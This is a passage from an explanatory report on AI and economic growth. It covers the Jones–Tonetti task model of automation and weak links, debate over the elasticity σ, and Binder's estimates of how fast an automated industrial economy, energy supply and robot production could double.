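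That finding may already be out of date. In early November, Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on Anthropic, which found that progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is independent of Anthropic but relied on the company's unpublished data and internal measure of capability.

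The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argued that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also argued that OpenAI's figures show AI automating only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that there was no sign yet of acceleration. The METR report weakens the third argument, but the METR survey of technical workers implies a loop strength close to his estimate. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

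Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself be a software intelligence explosion, because AI could speed up research once and the pace might then stay the same or fall as ideas became harder to find. The evidence also doesn't show that the higher pace would continue if the chip supply stopped growing, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips throughout.

Forecasters should still take a one-off doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress seriously, because it would make chips and power less important. If computing power grew fivefold a year, raising the annual growth in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold would cut the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute from 2.6 years to 1.8. Slowing the growth of computing power to twofold a year, without affecting algorithms, would then add about seven months, compared with 16 at the old pace of algorithmic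 progress.

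## Why might a few slow tasks hold back economic growth?

AI could speed up research and software enormously while the economy grew only slightly faster. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Americans adopted electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers during that period, but the long-run growth rate stayed about the same. The Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a set of slides for a talk, that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could be the next to do so.

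Jones also thinks AI could raise growth a great deal, but slowly, because of weak links. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculation to run and what to do with the answer. Jones compares such tasks to the rubber seal, or O-ring, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however good the other parts were.

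### A model of tasks

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti build a model of the US economy based on this idea. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change, and some have since.

In the model, production requires a fixed set of tasks. The elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output. Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so a firm automates the task once a machine can do it for less than a worker.

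Suppose a task costs $100 whether a worker or a machine does it. Switching to the machine saves nothing at first. But if the machine improves by 3.6% a year and the worker does not improve, after 20 years the machine will do the task for about half the worker's cost. Automation therefore adds to growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

Jones and Tonetti use this to divide up the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that more workers and equipment can't explain:

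productivity growth = growth common to all tasks + (machines' share of costs × machines' lead).

In US private business between 1950 and 2023, machines and other capital received 35% of income on average, and machines improved at their tasks an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year faster, at least, than people did at theirs. Multiplying these two figures gives about 1.3 points, slightly more than the measured growth of 1.2% a year. That leaves about −0.1% a year for the growth common to all tasks.

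### Why σ = 0.3?

The model's results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Nobody has measured it directly, so they start from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A 2022 review of those studies by Gechert and colleagues found an average of 0.3, while studies from 2021 and 2025 estimated 0.5–0.7 and 0.4–0.5, respectively. Because these figures include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise, they should be upper limits on σ.

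Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have responded to falling computer prices by buying enough additional computers to raise this share. It did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3% of private business output, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computing, though it does little to show whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.6.

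### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become very cheap, and with σ below 1, firms would have spent a shrinking share of their money on them. By 2023, almost none of the income in private business would have gone to machines, compared with the actual 42%, so better machines would have added almost nothing to growth. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened.

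The same calculation for agriculture gives 28%. For other industries, the data start in 1987, and the estimated losses since then are 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computers. These estimates assume that machines would have improved just as quickly if firms had been unable to give them new tasks, but companies would probably have spent less on developing them in that case.

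The calculation requires the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. Its estimates for private business rose from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023, equivalent to firms automating an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

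The table shows how the results for private business change with σ and with this automation rate.

| Assumption | Yearly growth common to all tasks, at most | Machines' lead, at least | Productivity growth lost without further automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not given |

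A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. Automation remains important at every value of σ in the table, but halving the automation rate removes nearly all of the evidence that it matters. If machines lead by only 0.1 points and receive at most 42% of income, the method can establish a loss of at most about 0.04 points of growth a year. The 87% figure is therefore only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates.

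In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti found that essentially all productivity growth would have disappeared without automation. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. In the January draft, they called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results, and in their March draft they still planned to repeat the queries many times to check that the answers are consistent.

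### Doing part of the economy infinitely well

The model also gives an upper limit on what AI could add by taking over one part of the economy. Let X₁ be the tasks that AI takes over and X₂ all the others, with weights a and b. Output Y is then given by

Y^ρ = aX₁^ρ + bX₂^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

In competitive markets, each group's share of GDP equals its share of the right-hand side. If X₁ accounts for a share s, the term for the other tasks, bX₂^ρ, equals (1 − s)Y^ρ.

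Now let AI do the tasks in X₁ infinitely well. Because σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X₁^ρ shrinks to zero as X₁ grows. Only the other term is left, and the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 0.9%, since (1/0.98)^(0.3/0.7) is about 1.009.

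Jones and Tonetti note that about two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning work a person could do at a computer. The share s is then one third, and output is 1.5 to the power 0.43, or 1.19, times today's. They report the gain as 18%. The table gives output as a multiple of today's for other values of s and σ.

| Share done infinitely well | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
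|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 0.3, making 95% of the economy infinitely productive would multiply output by only 3.6, about as much as 65 years of growth at 2%. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, even if only software becomes infinitely productive. An error in σ that would barely affect the estimate for software changes the estimate for 95% of the economy by a factor of thousands.

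Jones has since published his argument as an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the journal's managing editor, Jones calculates in the essay that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%. This is similar to the earlier result, but he now assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs instead of a third. With that share, the formula gives 19% only if σ is 0.2. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

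A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the US rate for that decade. Other economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth over a decade are much lower, ranging from less than 0.1 points a year (Daron Acemoglu) to 0.7 (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel).

The formula also leaves out any work that people take up after AI replaces them, because it holds the amount of all other work fixed. If every former office worker took up manual work and did it as well as existing manual workers, the manual workforce would double. With the same amount of equipment and σ = 0.3, output would then be 48% higher instead of 19%. Most of these workers would need years of retraining, so the true figure would probably lie between the two for a long time.

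### Two simulated futures

Machines take over more tasks each year, including some in research. Jones and Tonetti therefore add a feedback loop to their model, in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting growth funds more research. They simulate the economy from 2020 onward with two rates of machine improvement. In one simulation, machines improve at the rate measured for private business as a whole, and in the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

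| | Historical patterns continue | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

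The model has no limits on land, materials or energy, so its infinite income is a mathematical result that no real economy could reach. The result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If they eventually take over everything, growth explodes at either speed. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. But in the simulation based on historical patterns, this makes no visible difference for the next 75 years, so a forecaster using it over that period doesn't need to know whether machines will ever do every task.

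Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which is roughly

(people's yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output.

Growth keeps accelerating if the result is above 1. With historical figures, the formula gives (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or just under 1. With an automation rate of 4%, as in the computer simulation, it gives about 2. The historical result is so close to the threshold that small changes decide whether growth keeps accelerating. If σ were 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, the result would be 1.3. The loop was above the threshold in the January draft and is just below it in the March draft. The forecast gain by 2060 changed much less, from 19% to 13%.

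Jones's May 2026 slides show slightly higher growth under historical patterns and noticeably higher growth in the fast simulation, which now reaches 13% by 2040. But the fast simulation's dates are probably too early, because it has the economy growing at more than 4% a year from 2020, which did not happen. It is more useful for estimating how long income would take to explode once machines everywhere began to improve like computers, which is a little under 40 years. If that improvement began in 2030, income would explode in the late 2060s.

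### Waiting for the factory to change

Factory electrification is the best-known historical case of a technology delayed by missing complements. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, according to Rinehart's testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee (2026). The testimony draws on a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, who called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

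In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a central shaft that drove all the machines, so the machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them. Electric motors could go anywhere, but to benefit, owners had to rearrange the factory and the work in it, as Jones explained in a talk that the blog survival8 (2026) wrote up. He added that computers likewise needed spreadsheets, word processors and databases before they were much use to most businesses.

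Factory owners had a better source of power available for decades but were slow to use it well. Delay in the task model has a different cause, because firms in the model switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper. The model's automation rates come from a period that includes delays like the factory owners', so it accounts for them indirectly. A forecaster who added several decades to the model's dates for reorganisation would count part of the delay twice.

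The comparison with AI seems weakest for office work. Factory buildings last for decades, so an owner might reasonably wait for the old one to wear out. A drop-in AI remote worker would use the same software and messages as a human colleague, so a company could start using it without rebuilding anything. Companies would still need to change who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes, as Anthropic found when human code review became its constraint. But the AI could help plan those changes, which should take years at most, not half a century.

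The comparison is more convincing for physical work, where buildings, roads and safety rules may all have to change. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. In 2005, a car drove itself across a desert in a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years later.

Electrification is also only one possible precedent. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but the effect faded once everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope are kinds of technology with longer-lasting effects on growth. If AI resembles the microscope, which helped scientists make further discoveries, much of its effect could come through research rather than the reorganisation of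 existing businesses.

### Could automation come sooner?

The most direct objection to the simulations is that they use past automation rates. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much office work. The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation, because it expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030.

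Jones and Tonetti list tasks they think people will probably do for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. It bases this largely on METR's time horizons, which it expects to generalise to physical work. That is a large extrapolation, because METR measures software tasks, and machines that work in a demonstration can take a long time to work everywhere, as with self-driving cars.

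Even in office work, automating most of a job may not replace the person who does it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, and that their remaining work becomes more valuable when AI takes over some of their tasks.

This disagreement is mostly about when robots will automate work and has little to do with economics. Bayesian Investor thinks the model would also forecast fast growth if given earlier automation dates. A forecaster can therefore accept the model but reject both simulations.

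### Could the essential tasks change?

The model assumes that production has always required the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as a new way of doing an old task: a satellite-guided tractor, for example, still tills the soil. They considered letting new products add new tasks, but that made the model much more complicated.

In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks holding them back. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) partly supports him with a related model in which machines improve at a task by collecting data on it. If tasks are complements, investment flows towards those with little data, and the share of automated tasks keeps rising.

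However, companies have always had reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rates already include the results. Coey's objection matters most if AI makes research easier to direct, so that a company could tackle a difficult task by assigning a million automated researchers to it. That seems plausible for tasks such as checking contracts, but extra researchers might help much less with tasks that require better robot hands or years of safety testing.

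Some tasks that are essential now might also stop limiting the growth of physical industry. Kindergarten teaching, for example, counts towards GDP, but robots do not need it to build a solar farm. If people kept spending much of their income on services that only people could provide, GDP might grow slowly while mines, factories and power stations multiplied. Bayesian Investor makes a similar point, and expects the weak links after 2030 to be things like energy rather than human labour.

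### Do past elasticities still apply?

All the evidence for σ comes from economies in which people did most of the thinking. Coey doubts that the model's parameters would stay the same once AI can do it. He suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment in AI, which would relieve the shortage caused by slow growth in human labour.

This change is smaller than it looks, because the model already treats people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task. A digital worker that takes over a task from a person is, in effect, a better machine. The parameter σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and it need not change when software does the work. For example, more legal advice from AI does not reduce the need for plumbing.

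But digital workers could multiply much faster than ordinary equipment, and the model would have to include this. Coey also notes that the model does not let AI make people better at the tasks they keep. AI could strengthen a weak link this way without automating it. For example, an electrician who can ask an AI system to diagnose a fault might finish twice as many jobs in a day while still doing the wiring.

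Another problem with using past estimates of σ is that economists derive them from moderate changes in wages and prices, while the infinite-automation formula applies σ to an unlimited change. If cognitive work becomes nearly free, people might find ways to rearrange production that were never worthwhile before, which would raise σ. It might also fall if firms had already made all the easy substitutions. The value changes from 0.3 to what appears to be 0.2 in Jones's later work, which shows how much judgement the choice involves.

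Coey's last major criticism is that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI research speeds up further AI research no more than other research does. The model therefore cannot represent a software intelligence explosion. Some other economic models allow runaway growth despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes one in which growth becomes explosive if automation advances fast enough.

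### The date of AI and the date of its effects

The task model is little help in predicting when AI will reach research automation or cognitive automation. It doesn't measure what AI systems can do, and a shortage of electricians or nurses would not stop an AI company from automating its own research. Both milestones could arrive in the early 2030s even if economic growth then followed historical patterns and stayed below 3% for decades.

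Weak links could still delay AI itself by limiting investment in it. In the model, income goes to whatever remains scarce. If AI made cognitive work extremely abundant, the price of that work would collapse, and much of the gain would go to the people and companies providing everything else, just as the share of income going to computers has fallen since 2000. AI companies might then earn too little to keep expanding their computing budgets. Their computing power would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, which would mainly delay milestones still far off.

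The forecast date of AI's economic effects depends heavily on the model used. If a forecaster defines transformative AI as AI that raises GDP growth to 10% a year, the fast simulation in the March draft implies a date around 2040, while the historical one implies a date no earlier than 2075. The same AI system could exist in both cases, but machines take over the remaining tasks at different speeds. Evidence about robots, construction and care work should therefore change this forecast much more than another record on a mathematics test.

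Jones argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may bring the risks sooner, because damaging a single link can cause great harm. Someone could use an AI system that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system long before AI can rewire a house.

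## How fast could energy and industry grow once AI and robots can do the work?

Growth stays slow as long as some essential tasks need people. If machines could do all the physical work too, including mining, construction and repairs, the economy could manufacture its own workers. AI would then speed up the growth of technologies that now expand slowly, such as power stations. Forecasters call this an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories and output keeps doubling.

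The most detailed estimates are in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He assumes that AI and robots can do every job that production requires. He also assumes at first that no other technology improves, so his initial estimates describe today's factories running without human workers.

### A growth limit from input-output tables

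Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity an aluminium smelter uses per dollar of metal. Binder combines the US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, with records of how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out.

Suppose an economy has only one industry, in which 100 machines produce the equivalent of 100 new machines a year. Thirty of these go into raw materials and ten replace machines that have worn out. If people consume nothing, the other 60 add to the stock, which grows at a rate of 0.6 a year.

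With many industries, each has to produce enough for all the others to grow at the same pace:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. A gives the inputs used up per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output. The highest growth rate g that satisfies the equation is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. Because growth compounds continuously, the doubling time in years is 0.693 ÷ g.

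The table gives doubling times as Binder adds one complication after another. Each row includes those above it.

| Included in the calculation | Equipment used as much as today | Equipment used around the clock, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
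| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

Today, physical output takes decades to double. The cost of robots makes little difference to how fast it could grow, because a robot would pay for itself quickly. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and compares it with a worker paid $30 an hour. Working nearly every hour of the year, the robot would do about $260,000 worth of work and repay its price in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing power, the 11 months in the second row would rise only to 18 months.

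Economic theory gives some support to the idea that automating research without robots may not be enough to transform the physical economy. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could reproduce themselves, but that automating research alone might not have this effect.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

These growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Machinery is about 1% of US output now and would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy, while construction would rise from 5% to 20%. The United States would first have to build that economy with the few machine-tool makers and metal works it has.

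In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Machinery and metals could double within months, because they start small and can use other industries' output to expand. Electricity would grow more slowly because energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less output from other industries to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a great deal of equipment.

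The model keeps people's consumption at or above its present level. If half of all output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to start working, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes just under seven years. Investing more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Tearing down houses and shops for parts would save a few months at most.

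The time output takes to double does not depend much on how many investors take part. In a simpler calculation, output doubles in about five years if 13% of GDP goes into building the automated economy, and in about twelve if only 0.1% does. Investing 130 times less makes the wait a little over twice as long, because the automated part grows exponentially whatever its starting size.

Production methods would probably change too. American factories have spent decades replacing workers with equipment, which makes sense when labour is expensive. If labour were nearly free, a steel mill from 1947, with more workers and less machinery, might be the better design. Building cheap machines that wear out quickly would also make sense, since a 30-year machine would spend most of its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy. With these changes and no new technology, *The AI Industrial Explosion*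 puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

### Energy as the slowest sector

An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The industry's growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by this time. Binder calculates payback times for an economy without the offices and other equipment that only human workers need. He compares today's energy supply with electricity from ordinary solar farms.

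| Sector | Payback with today's energy supply | Payback with electricity from solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Whether energy comes from today's supply or from solar power, the sector with the longest payback is an energy sector. The whole economy can grow at a continuous rate of at most 1.15 a year with today's supply, doubling in about 7 months, and 0.48 with solar power, doubling in about 17 months. These figures leave out construction delays, which lower the limit with today's supply to about 0.88, or a doubling every nine and a half months.

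Energy limits growth much more tightly in the solar case than with today's supply. Solar's payback of 1.6 years caps growth at 0.64 a year, not far above the whole-economy limit of 0.48. With today's supply, oil and gas alone would allow growth of 9 a year, but the whole economy is limited to 1.15 because its industries have to supply one another. Removing any one constraint therefore raises the limit only modestly. If energy were free, the limit would rise to about 1.5, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 5.5, and machine tools and steel would then hold growth back.

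An automated economy would probably have to stop growing at the faster rate fairly early. Binder estimates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate. A forecaster who expects many doublings should therefore give more weight to the solar figure, unless solar panels change.

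### Solar panels that last a year

Most of the material in today's solar panels protects them from about 25 years of weather. Binder designs one to last a single year. It is a plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground. The film has two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts a quarter of this to electricity, and dust, heat and wiring reduce that by a fifth, leaving 40 watts. Making a square metre of film takes about 4.1 megajoules, which it returns in 1.2 days. A complete system also needs cables, converters, batteries and perhaps a transmission line. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre line, the energy payback time is 10.4 days.

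The factories that make all this take energy to build as well. When growth is fast, most factories are new and have produced little to spread that energy over, so the payback time rises with the growth rate g, here measured per day:

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g.

The growth rate g can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, so the two have to be solved together. The payback time is 18.7 days, and the shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times that, or 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build factories raises it to 16 days. Versions with other transmission distances or without batteries give 9 to 23 days, and slow transport between factories could raise the minimum to about a month.

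This is a limit for energy production only, and it requires several things that do not exist yet:

- robot labour so plentiful that materials never wait for a worker, and supply chains with almost no queues;
- mass-produced perovskite film that survives a year outdoors;
- iron-air batteries that also last a year, although developers have shown that an important catalyst works only for hundreds of hours;
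- enough land, with permission to use it as fast as robots can cover it;
- replacements for scarce materials such as caesium and iodine, whose current reserves would run out at about 100 terawatts, or five to six times the world's present power use.

Binder developed the design with help from Anthropic's Claude and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. The broad result is more reliable because it comes mostly from using less material. Even if the true doubling time were three times the estimate, it would still be under two months.

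Growth this fast could not last long. If such panels supplied the 18 terawatts the world uses and doubled every 16 days, they would cover all the land on Earth in less than five months. The design is evidence that energy need not hold back an automated economy for years, but it is weaker evidence that energy output would double every two weeks.

### Three stages of physical growth

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought described the industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. In the third, nanotechnology produces tiny machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

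Binder's calculations agree closely with their estimate for the second stage but make their estimate for the first look optimistic. He finds that energy output would take about five years to grow eightfold even with robots, round-the-clock operation and no construction delays. To meet the first estimate, human workers with good advice would have to do better than that. He also reports that the best tenth of factories in a typical industry produce at least 50% more than the average one from the same inputs, and that only about a third of this gap is likely to reflect things AI could fix. Most of a tenfold gain would therefore have to come from new technology rather than better management.

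The speed of growth in the third stage depends on whether nanotechnology avoids moving things over long distances. Tiny machines that sent power across a country and stored it overnight would need conductors and batteries, and Binder expects their energy supply to take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

### Bodies or control software?

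According to Binder, an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote work such as animation and mechanical engineering already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control. If he is right, robots are hardly a separate condition for physical transformation. Anything that delays cognitive automation would also delay robots, and once it arrives, manufacturers would only have to build the bodies. If building the bodies is the main obstacle, however, the timeline for robots is separate from the timeline for cognitive automation.

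In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will be able to sustain itself without people, a milestone Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack intelligence, as self-driving cars did. Lee agrees that the software might be good enough within ten years, but doubts that there would be enough capable robots for it to control.

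Lee argues that robot hands fall short of human hands, which are full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. His more important complaint is that robots break. A prototype may need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects repairs and thin profits are among the reasons.

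Binder's best evidence on the other side comes from machines under human control. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, the machine's hardware must be good enough for that work. Amputees also farm and weld with a simple two-part hook that has no sense of touch.

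This answers the complaint about hands fairly well but barely addresses repairs. People use remote manipulators where nobody can safely go, so the machines can be worth using even if they are expensive and need a lot of maintenance. Binder's $30,000 robot does about $5,000 worth of work in a week. If it broke down every week, as in an example Lee gives, it would be worth using only if each repair cost less than $5,000, including the lost working time. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands would still be very useful, because people could redesign other machines to suit them.

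Humanoid robot production is growing quickly from a low base. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and forecasts over 50,000 for the year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower count of 19,100 for the same half-year.

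Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, research and the collection of training data at more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and manufacturing at 13%. TechNode reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, but that category may well include robots hired out to perform. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, with most of the growth coming from theme parks, shops and similar places, while factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Sales therefore show that companies can make robots in quantity, but are weak evidence that the robots can replace workers.

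Binder's model of the transition passes 20 million robots in about its fourth year. To get there, production would have to reach about 10 million a year, or 200 times the 2026 forecast. Reaching that rate would take nearly eight years if production doubled each year, and just under four if it kept growing at the fourfold annual rate of the first half of 2026. The market forecast in TechNode is only 500,000 a year by 2030. This does not contradict Binder, who expects much faster growth because investors would put far more money into robots once AI could operate them. But it does suggest that few robots will be available for AI to operate if cognitive automation comes before 2030.

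Automation does not require humanoid robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. Lee expects companies to keep preferring these specialised machines, with people doing the last 1–5% of the work. He therefore regards humanoid sales as an early sign of whether that human share is disappearing. Cotra would rather track whether the number of people needed to keep AI systems running falls. She guesses that today's systems need tens of millions.

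### What could slow the doubling?

Binder's growth rates are the maximum that production methods allow. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections to expecting growth about ten times faster than today's, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Input-output tables can help assess production bottlenecks, but not regulation.

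Permits are the clearest omission. For his faster estimates, Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and that construction takes no longer than the quickest projects so far, such as a Tesla factory in Shanghai that went up in 168 days. He gives a simple formula for the effect of delay. If equipment produces a times its own value in new equipment each year, and the new equipment starts work after a delay of τ years, then

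g = a × e^(−gτ).

The table applies this to equipment that can produce its own value in six months or in three.

| Delay before new equipment starts work | Doubling time if equipment produces its own value in six months | Doubling time if it takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2 months |
| Six months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Two years | 14 months | 10 months |
| Five years | 24 months | 19 months |

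If approval takes five years, about as long as a new US power plant typically waits for a grid connection, making the equipment twice as productive shortens the time output takes to double by only a fifth. Output could still double about every two years, provided the authorities process any number of applications at once and approve them all.

Governments might ban the robots. Binder replies that a ban would be hard to keep up, because any state or country that allowed them would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. Such competition does put pressure on politicians, but they do not always give in to it. Texas had strong reasons to attract data centres and still paused new ones when voters worried about their electricity bills.

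The transition model also assumes a single planner directs every industry's output to where it helps growth most. In reality, mines, building sites and power lines belong to many owners, who may hold out for a better price or refuse to sell. A government at war could override them, but an ordinary company would have to negotiate. The first doubling seems the most vulnerable to these delays, since it depends on land and equipment that people already own and use.

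A lack of demand need not hold back early growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, or roughly the first seven or eight years on his timetable. Later growth would need another reason to keep building, and one commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another suggested arms races, which have no natural limit, but a forecaster who relies on them must also predict politics.

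Chips may limit growth more than the tables suggest. One of the same commenters had expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and expanding it involves long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. This is a serious gap, because the tables do not list ASML's lithography machines separately, and those machines have no substitute for making the most advanced chips. Elsewhere he accepts that robots, vehicles and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer.

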